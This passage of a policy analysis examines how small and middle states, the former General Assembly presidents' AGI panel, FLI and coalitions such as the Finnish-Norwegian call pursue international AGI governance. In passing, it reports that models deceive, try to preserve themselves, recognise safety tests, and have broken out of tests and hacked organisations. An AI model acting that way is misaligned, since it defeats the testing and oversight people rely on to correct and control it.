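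All three governments had domestic work to point to before they brought others together, and they have officials who work on digital policy full time. Most of the Forum's members lack these advantages. A Libyan official writes in a comment printed in the Playbook that some countries are "still feeling their way".

RSIS and Lupel and colleagues both present the strategy as open to small states in general, but nearly all their examples are successes. A state that spent ten years building expertise and never got to chair anything would not appear in either publication. Specialising also leaves less time for other issues. A Pacific island state with three diplomats in New York will usually assign them to climate change or fisheries, which seems a reasonable choice.

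### Frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

The Forum does not appear to have taken a joint position on frontier AI, AGI or superintelligence in 2025 or 2026. Its digital branch has continued to share experience. In September 2026 Teo told an event at the UN that not every country needs its own frontier models, and that countries should get support to adapt existing ones to their languages and needs. The Business Times' *AI innovation should be measured by impact on people* lists the branch among the channels Singapore uses to pass on what it has learned.

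Singapore has gone much further when speaking only for itself. On 26 September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, a broad treaty of principles that later agreements could fill in, like the UN's climate convention. He named loss of control of autonomous systems as one of three main risks and thought it too late to call for a halt, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*.

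Balakrishnan also suggested that countries find ways to report serious AI incidents quickly across borders, as CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports. This would bring back the incident reports that the Assembly dropped from the Advisory Body's plan in 2025.

That same month Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the EU in a declaration calling for binding government oversight of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. Finland and Norway, which each have fewer than six million people, led the initiative. Small states were therefore behind one of the strongest government texts on frontier AI of 2026, though they did not use the Forum for it.

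One reason may be that other members want different things. Geoffrey Hanley, acting prime minister of Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has fewer than 50,000 people, also spoke about AI in the General Debate that September. According to SKN Pulse's *The Next Great Divide Must Not Be Digital* (2026), he asked for computing power, data, skills, energy and investment, and for a voice in how others develop the technology. The account mentions no concern about loss of control.

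These requests are compatible, and Balakrishnan made both in one speech in October 2026. He said that small states must have a say in the rules for technology and need research, talent and infrastructure to use it. CNA's *Small states must have say as world shapes new compact* reports that he compared today's technology companies with the British and Dutch East India companies, which once had armies and governed territory, but hoped the likeness would not go that far.

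The Forum's informal rules don't prevent its chair from proposing a joint statement along these lines. Singapore may have judged that 108 governments would agree only on something too vague to be useful. It may also want to keep the Forum out of a dispute between the United States and China, whose companies it hosts.

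## The AGI panel of former General Assembly presidents

The most direct attempt to get the General Assembly to debate AGI by name came from outside government. In 2023 the Millennium Project, a think tank of futurists in Washington, began studying how to govern AGI. Two years later its chief executive, Jerome Glenn, chaired an expert panel that asked the Assembly for a special session on the subject. The panel worked for an association of former Assembly presidents, so it had access to senior people at the UN but no vote.

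### The Millennium Project's study

The study began with 22 questions about AGI, from how it might develop to whether it should have rights. The Millennium Project collected answers from 55 people it considered experts or thought leaders. Its press release, *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023), lists Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Elon Musk among them. According to its report *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), staff interviewed only some of the 55, received written answers from others, and took the views of the rest from statements they had made online. All 55 came from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Canada, the EU or Russia. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, paid for this phase.

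The 55 experts disagreed about when AGI might arrive. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought it might be possible within a decade. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who later joined the panel, expected the missing ideas to take at least ten years to find, and perhaps ten more to work at scale. The press release of August 2023 described AGI as possible in "the next few years". Glenn used the release to call for a UN convention on AGI and a UN agency to enforce it, three months before his organisation first asked people to rate these proposals.

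The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports the results of a Real-Time Delphi, a survey that stays open for weeks while participants read each other's comments and revise their answers. Participants scored 41 possible requirements for governing AGI and five models of global governance. Among the design features for a UN agency, 70 per cent of respondents gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to a way of switching off an AGI that breaks its operating rules. Compliance with a possible UN convention came next, with 57 per cent. Only 29 per cent scored software inside every AGI that lets regulators audit it continuously as highly. Critics of the off switch pointed out that attackers could use it too.

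| Global governance model | Rated high or very high for effectiveness (per cent) |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and non-governmental groups, with narrow AI systems that apply the rules and report back | 51 |
| A UN AGI agency that leaves some tasks to the ITU, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme | 47 |
| No central control: AGI emerges from many developers and nobody owns it | 45 |
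| The most powerful AI chips go into a few internationally supervised computing centres, open equally to all treaty members | 42 |
| A UN AI agency with one division for current AI, including frontier models, and another for AGI | 41 |

A UN agency and a world where nobody controls AGI scored almost the same, even though they are nearly opposites. The results seem to reflect a divided group more than support for any one plan.

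The respondents were also self-selected. The Millennium Project invited everyone who studied or worked on the subject to take part in its *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023). The *Invitation to participate in AGI global governance*, posted on the effective altruism movement's forum, allowed people to answer only the questions they felt comfortable with. Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 answered at least one question. The summary in The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) puts the survey's size at 335 people and does not mention that about a third of them answered no questions.

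Some of the recommendations are also hard to connect to anything an engineer could do. Examples are that developers should prove an AGI is safe before they get a licence, and that the AGI should respect Asimov's three laws of robotics. These laws come from science fiction stories, many of which are about the laws going wrong.

### From an open letter to a panel

On 9 September 2024 the Millennium Project and two scholarly associations wrote to Philémon Yang, a former prime minister of Cameroon and the incoming president of the General Assembly. The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024) puts the number of signatories at 230. The signatories wanted a special session on AGI at which states would set up a "committee of the willing" to draft a convention. The convention would have two parts, one on narrow AI and one on AGI, and could lead to a UN agency for both.

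Yang could not have granted this request. The president of the Assembly chairs its debates and can arrange briefings, but under the UN Charter a special session requires a request from the Security Council or from a majority of member states, currently 97. One state can start the process by asking the Secretary-General for a session. He then has to consult all the others, and they have 30 days to agree. The campaign had 230 signatures from politicians, executives and academics, but it also needed at least one willing government.

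The Millennium Project had also sent a paper, *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, to the consultations on the Global Digital Compact. Two weeks after the letter, states adopted the Compact, which contained no commitment on AGI.

Glenn had more success with the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA), an association of former Assembly presidents that dates from 1992. The Council meets once a year and offers support to the sitting president. The futurist David Wood compares it to the British House of Lords in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), a post on his blog dw2. The Lords have more power than the Council, however, because they can amend and delay laws.

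The Council invited Glenn to its meeting in Seoul in autumn 2024 (Glenn, 2024, *Mini Trip Report Korea*). Its members then adopted a declaration calling for a group of experts to write a statement on AGI for the Assembly's president, which would lead to a special session. They asked Glenn to form and chair the panel on the basis of the Millennium Project's study (The Millennium Project, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*).

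The panel's terms of reference appear in the Spanish edition of its final report, UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)*. Members were to stress the urgency of the subject and concentrate on AGI, which the terms describe as not yet existing. The terms also describe a special session as probably the quickest and most cost-effective way to start a global dialogue. The panel's main recommendation was therefore in its terms of reference from the start, and the panel had little reason to compare it with alternatives.

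The members met online from January 2025 and had to prepare a first version for the Council's meeting in Bratislava in early April. The final report went to the president of the Assembly, and the Millennium Project published it on 28 May 2025. It is eight pages long without the appendix.

### The report of May 2025

The panel defined AGI by human-level performance in most cognitive tasks. The narrower definition in its terms of reference, taken almost word for word from the Millennium Project's survey, also required an AGI to be able to learn, edit its own code and act autonomously.

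Anyone drafting a treaty would have to choose between the two definitions. A system can do most mental tasks as well as a person without being able to rewrite itself, so the panel's definition might already cover products on sale that the other would exclude. Glenn (2026) treats the two definitions as successive stages in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of briefing slides. "Early AGI" matches human intelligence in diverse tasks, and some people think it already exists. "Mid AGI" rewrites its own code and improves itself, and could be two to five years away.

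All nine members thought AGI could arrive by 2030, though they disagreed about when to expect it. They grouped the likely consequences of doing nothing under six headings:

- irreversible consequences, if AI systems that improve themselves and run infrastructure escape reliable human oversight
- weapons of mass destruction, including help with biological or nuclear weapons and large swarms of autonomous weapons
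- cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals and other critical infrastructure
- concentration of power, inequality and instability, if a few countries, companies or elites keep AGI to themselves
- existential risks, from misuse or from AGI systems that pursue their own goals and seek power
- the loss of benefits, such as new medicines and faster science, that well-managed AGI could bring

Only the fourth of these headings covers the complaints of most states without AI companies. The panel gave no probabilities and did not rank the risks, so diplomats could not tell from the report whether cyberattacks or human extinction should concern them first. It cited experiments by safety researchers to support its claim that current models already deceive people and try to preserve themselves. It also wrote that leading developers had no viable proposal for preventing the existential risks with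 high confidence.

### What the panel wanted from the UN

The special session was supposed to bring all states together to discuss four further proposals. The panel argued that only the UN could represent every nation, and that AGI might come before the end of the decade while international rules take years to build.

The main objection to a special session on AGI is that it would duplicate the Global Dialogue on AI, which states had already promised and whose terms diplomats were negotiating when the report came out. The panel argued that a session would help fulfil that promise. States could also have put any subject on the session's agenda, including military AI, which the Assembly excluded from the Dialogue three months later. But a special session, like a regular one, adopts recommendations, and states that prefer to avoid the subject can write a vague text there too.

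The panel's first proposal for the session was a Global AGI Observatory, which would track research and development that might lead to AGI and would give member states early warnings. The Assembly could create one by resolution, but paying for it from the UN budget would take a two-thirds majority. The observatory would also depend on companies, since nobody outside a laboratory can track a model that its developer has not disclosed, and the Assembly cannot order a company to report. The UN's Scientific Panel might do much of the same work. The AGI panel proposed that the observatory draw on the Scientific Panel's expertise, but did not explain why the UN would need both. The OECD had also started to develop indicators of progress towards AGI by June 2025, according to Glenn in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*.

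An international certification system would identify best practices and certify that an AGI was secure, under control, not deceptive and aligned with human values. Participation could be voluntary at first, but the system would matter only if the United States and China required their companies to take part. In the Millennium Project's earlier scheme, national governments would license AGI systems and a UN agency would certify the licensing procedures, so the inspectors would still be national.

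Certification is weak because nobody knows how to verify that an AGI shares human values, and people do not agree on what those values are. The panel's own footnotes cite research in which a model often recognised that it was undergoing a safety test. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test could be certified. An honest certifier might have to refuse every applicant. Some safety researchers would consider that the right result, but few governments with an AI industry would accept it.

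The panel also wanted a framework convention on AGI that would set shared objectives and sort systems into tiers of risk. Measures would range from technical standards and licences to joint international laboratories for the riskiest work, and the treaty would include red lines that developers may not cross. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so ratification by Costa Rica or Kenya would not change what happens in laboratories in California or Hangzhou. In the United States, ratification normally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

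If the panel was right that AGI could arrive by 2030, a convention could come too late. States signed the climate convention in 1992, and its first protocol with binding targets for rich countries entered into force in 2005. Supporters can answer that a convention could set a few red lines at the start, and that a text drafted in advance would save time if a serious accident changed minds. One panel member, José Jaime Villalobos, has since led work on a draft treaty. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister proposed a framework convention to the Assembly, but on AI safeguards generally.

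Last, the panel asked for a study, ideally expedited, of whether a UN agency for AGI would be feasible. This is the easiest proposal to agree to, since the Assembly could ask the Secretary-General for the study. But the Advisory Body had already decided against proposing such an agency in the 2024 United Nations report. A new study could check whether the Advisory Body's conditions for reconsidering had been met.

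### The comparison with the IAEA

The panel noted that some people had suggested a model like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They include the heads of leading AI companies. Altman has said the world may need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* quotes Hassabis as wanting a similar body to monitor unsafe projects, along with an international research centre for AGI and "a technical UN".

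The comparison with nuclear inspection is weak in several places. IAEA inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which are physical materials that come out of a limited number of large plants. A trained AI model is a file that a thief can copy in minutes. Chips are easier to count, which is the idea behind the supervised computing centres in the Millennium Project's survey. Only 42 per cent of those who rated that proposal thought it would be effective or very effective. Inspectors also know how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody has a similar threshold for AGI.

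The order of events is different too. Five states already had nuclear weapons when most of the world agreed to inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and the treaty does not oblige those five to accept inspections. An AGI treaty with the same terms would exempt the United States and China, whose laboratories most need inspecting. The IAEA's other job, helping states use nuclear technology peacefully, would suit AGI better because it resembles the capacity-building that developing countries want.

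The panel addressed this in one sentence, which said that AGI is far more complex to govern than nuclear energy and would need its own considerations. The Millennium Project (2023) survey material more bluntly described an agency of this type as "likely to be too static to manage AGI". Some survey participants doubted the approach because the UN had not stopped nuclear proliferation. This is a little unfair to the inspectors, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s.

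### A report that bound nobody

No government or UN office had to act on the report. The UN Charter does not provide for the Council of Presidents, and its members, all former Assembly presidents, no longer represent anyone there. The panelists served in a personal capacity, so a prominent Chinese adviser's participation did not commit China. The sitting Assembly president, who received the report, could circulate it or arrange a briefing but could not adopt its recommendations on behalf of the 193 member states.

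Some press coverage presented the panel's report as the UN's own. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, wrote that "the United Nations has warned" about human-level AI, and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* treated the report as a cautionary statement by the UN. In July 2025, Radiance News' *UN Sounds Alarm as AI Nears Human-Like Intelligence*, which cites NDTV, described the warning as a joint alert from "the UN's top leadership". Seven weeks later the General Assembly, which does speak for the member states, adopted its resolution on AI but did not include AGI in the mandate of either new body.

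The journalists' mistake is understandable, because "High-Level Expert Panel" sounds much like the Secretary-General's own High-level Advisory Body, and the Council has "UN" in its title. The Millennium Project (2025) also used the label loosely, calling the group the "UN High-Level AGI Expert Panel" in a September 2025 news item. The confusion may have brought the report more readers, but it probably didn't help it much among diplomats, who know what the Council is.

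### Who sat on the panel

The table sorts the nine members by UN regional group.

| Regional group | Panel members |
|---|---|
| Western European and Others | Jerome Glenn (United States), Millennium Project; Yoshua Bengio (Canada), chair of the International AI Safety Report; Stuart Russell (United Kingdom and United States), Berkeley |
| Eastern European | Jaan Tallinn (Estonia), co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; Mariana Todorova (Bulgaria), former member of parliament |
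| Latin American and Caribbean | Renan Araujo (Brazil), Institute for AI Policy and Strategy; José Jaime Villalobos (Costa Rica), Future of Life Institute |
| Asia-Pacific | Lan Xue (China), chair of a national expert committee on AI governance; Joon Ho Kwak (South Korea), Korean AI Safety Institute |
| African | None |

Earlier AI initiatives had also left out Africa more often than any other region. The panel also had no members from the Arab world, South Asia (including India), South-East Asia, or the small island states. Both Asian seats went to countries with large AI industries. The terms of reference specified five to eight international experts on AGI and did not mention regional balance.

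Four of the nine also came from two organisations that had already taken a position. Todorova chairs the Millennium Project's Bulgarian branch, and Tallinn and Villalobos are connected to the institute that had helped pay for the first phase of the study. Nobody on the panel thought AGI impossible in this decade. But unlike several members of the Advisory Body, none of them worked for a leading AI company, though Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind. Bengio and Russell are among the most cited computer scientists, and the Chinese member had standing with his government.

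A different panel might have made different proposals. The report has a good paragraph on inequality and mentions fair distribution of benefits, but it doesn't propose a fund, training for officials or access to computing power, which governments without AI companies had been requesting at every summit and UN meeting. It does propose monitoring the AI industry, but Malawi, for example, has no such industry and would have gained little from the report.

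### The search for a state to ask

When the report came out, official UN briefings were "expected in the coming months", according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). In September 2025, Glenn and Todorova discussed the proposals with the Council in New York and joined a dinner with Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's new president. The Council adopted a declaration that mentions AGI, and the Millennium Project hoped that an informal group of countries would take the lead. But in *Mini Trip Report*, Glenn (2025) described the briefing of member states as still being arranged.

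Glenn then appealed to the public. In slides from late 2025, he asked people to write to their president or foreign minister for a General Assembly session on AGI. He thought that the session, the agency and national licensing laws should all be in place within three years. He made the same case in *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article for the Club of Rome, a network of scholars and former officials. He argued there that shared fear had led to agreements on nuclear arms and could do so again. However, the most important of those agreements were between the United States and the Soviet Union, which owned most of the weapons, and the General Assembly had a small part in them.

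On 16 March 2026 the Club of Rome published an open letter to Baerbock, Guterres, his technology envoy and the co-chairs of the new Scientific Panel. In the Club's announcement, *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026), Glenn said the Scientific Panel would need a year to produce its first results, and that AI would have advanced by several generations by then. The letter, *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*, has 43 signatories, mostly academics and members of the Club, and none signed for a government. At least three, including Glenn, sit on the Millennium Project's board.

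The signatories also asked Baerbock's office to distribute the report to member states and brief them on it, which suggests that neither had happened in the ten months since publication. Their account of the technology was muddled. They described current AI systems as serving limited purposes such as medical diagnosis, but a paragraph later said that early forms of AGI had already arrived.

The Millennium Project's *Jerome Glenn Briefs UN Leaders and Tech Pioneers in China* (2026) reports that the Council and a Zhejiang University business school brought Glenn to Shanghai and Hangzhou in May 2026. The last slide of his briefing for the Council lists points for discussion, including that member states request a special session on AGI. Any single government could have made that request, but a year after the panel's report it was still only an idea. The list also includes "More Club of Rome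 letters", followed by a question mark. Glenn suggested working on model licensing laws through the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments. He also wanted the Scientific Panel to have an AGI working group, which Bengio, by then the Scientific Panel's co-chair, had told him it lacked.

No state appears to have asked for the special session by early December 2026. The evidence is indirect but fairly good. A formal request would oblige the Secretary-General to consult all 193 members, so it would probably become public, and the campaigners would have good reason to announce it. In August 2026, the newest entry on The Millennium Project's list of UN news was the Club of Rome letter. That month The Millennium Project (2026) released the combined study, with five scenarios up to 2035, and its press release does not mention a special session. The AI timeline in *From AI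 to 'killer robots'*, published by UNRIC, the UN's information service for Western Europe, does not include one among the steps up to July 2026 either.

Wood, who supports the proposals and wrote one of the scenarios, had said in 2025 that he doubted the Assembly would ever give the issue enough attention. Governments also have more ordinary reasons not to propose the session. A government that did so would have to find 96 others to support it, commit months of its diplomats' time, and explain why the Global Dialogue was not enough. It would also annoy the United States, which had rejected even the Dialogue, and would gain nothing for its own economy.

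The report's timing probably hurt it as well. It came out while Costa Rica and Spain were trying to get every state to accept the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue, and a rival proposal on AGI could have reopened the argument. Costa Rica and Estonia, which later co-chaired the Dialogue, each had a citizen on the AGI panel, but neither government seems to have taken up the panel's main request.

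## Campaigns to bring more states into an AGI agreement

The former Assembly presidents' panel needed one government to request a special session on AGI, and none appears to have come forward. Other campaigners have tried to recruit many governments at once. Most hope that states without leading AI companies can achieve more by acting together, and that the United States and China would eventually have to join any agreement these states reach.

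### A summit with one state

Rufo Guerreschi, the founder of the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, planned a summit in Geneva for 12 and 13 June 2024. He wanted a few states from different regions to call a constituent assembly, which would write the charter of a new international organisation. The organisation would ban unsafe AGI and run a public laboratory to build the most capable safe AGI and share it among the members. A government that can only buy AI would gain far more from part-ownership of such a laboratory than from training courses for officials.

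In *Time to face defeat, renew and regroup, to come back stronger*, Guerreschi compares this plan with the making of the US Constitution. Two American states convened three more at Annapolis in 1786, starting a process that led to a constitution ratified by all 13 states. He expected that once a few countries had fully joined his initiative, the others would easily follow, because nearly all countries were powerless alone.

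He doesn't mention which states went to Annapolis. Virginia, which called the meeting, had more people than any other state, and Pennsylvania also sent delegates. The closest equivalent for AI would be an invitation from Washington or Beijing. The 13 states also already shared a Congress.

Guerreschi was the initiative's only full-time worker, and he was unpaid. Seven states and three of the top five American AI laboratories showed some interest, but only one small state, which he doesn't name, joined. He postponed the summit, asking "how can you have a summit without states?"

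Guerreschi has since changed his mind about where to start. He now writes that even a perfect treaty with 100 signatories would not matter without the United States and China, so everything depends on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. He now leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The coalition has a budget of $7,500 a month and received seed money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants for work on extreme risks. According to Guerreschi, it has ten non-governmental organisations and more than 40 advisers, and in October 2025 it toured the United States looking for people who could influence Trump.

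### A treaty in parts

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has far more resources, including over 35 full-time staff and a large cryptocurrency donation that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin made in 2021. It gave $15,000 to José Jaime Villalobos, the Costa Rican lawyer who also sat on the former presidents' panel, to work out the legal side of a treaty banning misaligned AGI, meaning AGI that does not do what people intend. He began by comparing existing agreements on dangerous technologies and activities, from nuclear weapons to greenhouse gas emissions, according to FLI's *International Treaty on the Prohibition of Misaligned Artificial General Intelligence*.

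Villalobos now runs the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) work with international organisations. FLI does not appear to have published a complete treaty, but its website *Global Governance of AI* lists seven parts: red lines that no developer may cross, safety standards, technical cooperation, emergency response, benefit sharing, compliance mechanisms and institutions. FLI's survey of existing initiatives found none that covered emergency response or compliance. In June 2026 the institute announced an "AI Treaty Builder", an online tool that lets anyone put together an agreement from its components (Future of Life Institute's *What does global governance of AI look like?*).

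No government appears to have proposed an AGI treaty on the basis of this work, but governments cooperate with FLI on narrower subjects. In September 2026, six of them and the institute co-sponsored a forum in New York that called for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons.

FLI also asks states to act at home without waiting for a treaty. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants every country to license AI developers, make companies liable for harm, and shut out those that cannot meet basic safety requirements. He also wants a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors. A small state could pass such a law in a few months, but it would need people who can tell whether a frontier model is controllable, which even the leading companies' researchers have trouble doing.

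### Meetings and briefing papers

AI Safety Connect holds meetings about every six months, at the AI summits and the UN General Assembly. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes started the series after co-founding The Future Society, a think tank. One of its stated aims is to involve the "global majority", roughly the developing countries, in frontier AI safety. Its sponsors in New Delhi were FLI, the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, and Sympatico Ventures, an investment firm.

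About 250 people came to AI Safety Connect's main day of events during the New Delhi summit in February 2026. According to Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026), the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, told them that the middle powers had the largest share of the world economy and "together we form the majority". This is true only if nearly every country except the United States and China counts as a middle power.

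On 20 February, AI Safety Connect held a session for policymakers. The moderator, Eileen Donahoe, a former US diplomat who founded Sympatico Ventures, opened the panel by saying that middle powers could shape AI through pooled resources, market leverage, influence on norms and new kinds of regulation. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records the replies of two South-East Asian ministers. Josephine Teo of Singapore said that small states don't always get to set the rules for technology that comes from elsewhere. She wanted good evidence on which safety measures work, and compared the problem to deciding how long an airport should wait after an A380 takes off. Gobind Singh Deo of Malaysia said that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them, and wanted his region to build lasting institutions for this. Neither minister called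 for an AGI treaty in this account.

The World Economic Forum, the foundation that runs the annual Davos meetings, gets much of its income from member companies. It has a council on AGI, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, who was also on the former presidents' panel, and Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute. In April 2026 the council published two briefing papers, one on AI agents that escape control and one with a framework for international governance of AGI. A third paper, in May, advised governments to take steps that would be useful in any case instead of waiting for agreement on when AGI will arrive, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence*.

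The council gives states nothing to join or sign, so it is a campaign only in a loose sense. Its papers are addressed to policymakers in general, and no government appears to have adopted the framework.

### What these states have to bargain with

Supporters of a coalition claim that states without leading AI companies hold things the leaders need, that these states can agree on how to use them, and that the leaders would respond.

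The most detailed plan is *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a treaty design presented on the forum LessWrong. It starts from the position of a government that can neither compete in the race to superintelligence nor stop it. Such a government may ally with a superpower and hope that its ally will respect its sovereignty after winning, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".

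Under the treaty, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member continued with dangerous research, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Members would impose each penalty jointly, spreading any retaliation among them. The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population.

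Campaigners and supporters usually have some combination of the following assets in mind.

| Asset | Who has a lot of it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Every UN member has one in the General Assembly | Resolutions are recommendations, and the United States and China can veto Security Council decisions |
| Markets | EU, India, Japan | A company can leave a small market at little cost |
| Energy and sites for data centres | Gulf states, Norway, Malaysia | Governments compete to attract the same investment |
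| Minerals | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwanda, Chile | China does much of the refining |
| Chip-making equipment and memory chips | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | All three are close US allies |
| Legitimacy | Any large and varied group of states | It matters only to a leader that wants it |

The most valuable assets for an AGI agreement belong to a handful of fairly rich countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could in principle slow AI development everywhere. In practice, the Dutch government has kept these machines from China since 2019, largely because the United States asked it to. A small state without such assets, such as Saint Kitts and Nevis, still has a vote and would add a little legitimacy to a treaty by signing it.

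At least one state has used access to its market to change an AI company's behavior. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. But Italy has almost 60 million people and belongs to the EU, and the regulator asked for minor changes, not for the company to stop training a model.

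Importing states also depend on US AI companies. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models and ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide until 1 July. If a coalition carried out a threat to stop importing AI services, its own members would lose access to them, much as they lost access to Anthropic's two models for several weeks under the US order.

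Pooling computing power wouldn't change this soon. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece that favours cooperation among middle powers, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent, the EU 5 per cent and all other countries together about 5 per cent.

### Whether they can agree

The call that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026 is the best evidence that these states can organise themselves. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Half of the 20 countries have fewer than 10 million people, among them Iceland, Moldova and Bahrain. The group asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and asked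 governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The group grew quickly. *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*, in the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul, reports that leaders from 31 countries took part in an online meeting in late October, after which experts from interested states were to study possible international mechanisms. Guerreschi's initiative had won over one state in a year. The difference is partly that a president and a prime minister issued the invitations, and partly that several AI companies had just disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations.

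The text was also easy to sign. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates no agency, sets no thresholds and binds nobody. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) notes that Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch. No Latin American, Caribbean or Pacific island state signed either, and Kenya and South Africa were the only African signatories.

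By a rough calculation from recent national figures, the 20 launch signatories have about 15 per cent of the world's GDP but only 6 per cent of its population. Adding Britain, France and Japan would take the group past 20 per cent of GDP. To reach 20 per cent of population, it would need India or several of the largest developing countries, such as Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Brazil. The treaty design in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* therefore depends heavily on states that have mainly asked for access to AI, but it would begin with trade restrictions that reduce their access.

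FLI expects many countries behind the frontier to demand a share of the benefits in return for joining any agreement. The treaty's drafters could provide for this, but the United States can make the same offer to individual countries without asking them to give anything up. At the New Delhi summit, American officials promoted exports of chips, cloud services and models that partner countries could use to build their own systems, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), an analysis by Brookings, a Washington think tank. Singapore has signed the Finnish-Norwegian call and also belongs to the US-led supply pact. A government can do both without contradiction, at least until the coalition asks it to impose an embargo.

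Advocates of cooperation among middle powers disagree about its purpose. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* calls on them to stop anyone from building superintelligence. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that a group of "bridge powers" develop advanced AI together, as European countries did with particle physics at CERN and aircraft at Airbus. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) has the more modest aim of keeping middle powers from having to choose between American and Chinese technology. The same governments could probably pursue the last two aims together, but they would find it much harder to run a joint frontier AI laboratory while threatening other countries with economic isolation for doing similar research.

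### Whether the leaders would respond

AI companies have responded more than their governments. In November 2026, ten AI companies and a small group of governments signed a French-led declaration on AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere among the companies. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not sign.

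The declaration is voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, did not object to its contents but said that without regulators to follow up "it will never work" (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). The declaration is also weak evidence of bargaining power. Anthropic and OpenAI had both argued in June for an option to slow down frontier development, so they signed something close to their own position, and no government had threatened to cut off their access to a market.

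The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, are harder to persuade. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week as the Finnish-Norwegian call. China regularly advocates global AI governance and wants the support of developing countries, so a large group of states might have more influence there. But China would find it difficult to accept limits that the United States refused.

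The closest precedent is the long campaign by non-governmental groups and governments such as Austria and Mexico for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Supporters say the treaty makes the weapons less acceptable over time. They may be right, but people who expect superintelligence within a few years can't rely on a change that takes decades.

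*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* acknowledges that even complete economic isolation might not deter a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach, since it may accept enormous temporary losses for the chance of total victory. As a last resort, the paper proposes a right of self-defence against the most dangerous research. This is the least convincing part of the design, because the UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, few lawyers would count a training run as one, and the likely targets have nuclear weapons.

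*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) instead proposes starting with an agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training, and inspectors would track chips and check how their owners use them. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist yet, so neither approach is currently feasible.

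Middle powers could still help with either plan. In *We must pressure AI companies*, FLI's response to the Finnish-Norwegian call, Brakel (2026) asks countries to invest in hardware verification, meaning technical ways to check what AI chips are doing. A future deal between the United States and China would need this, and the research does not require either country's permission. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which make parts of the chip supply chain, would be well placed to do it.

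### Who asked the campaigns to speak?

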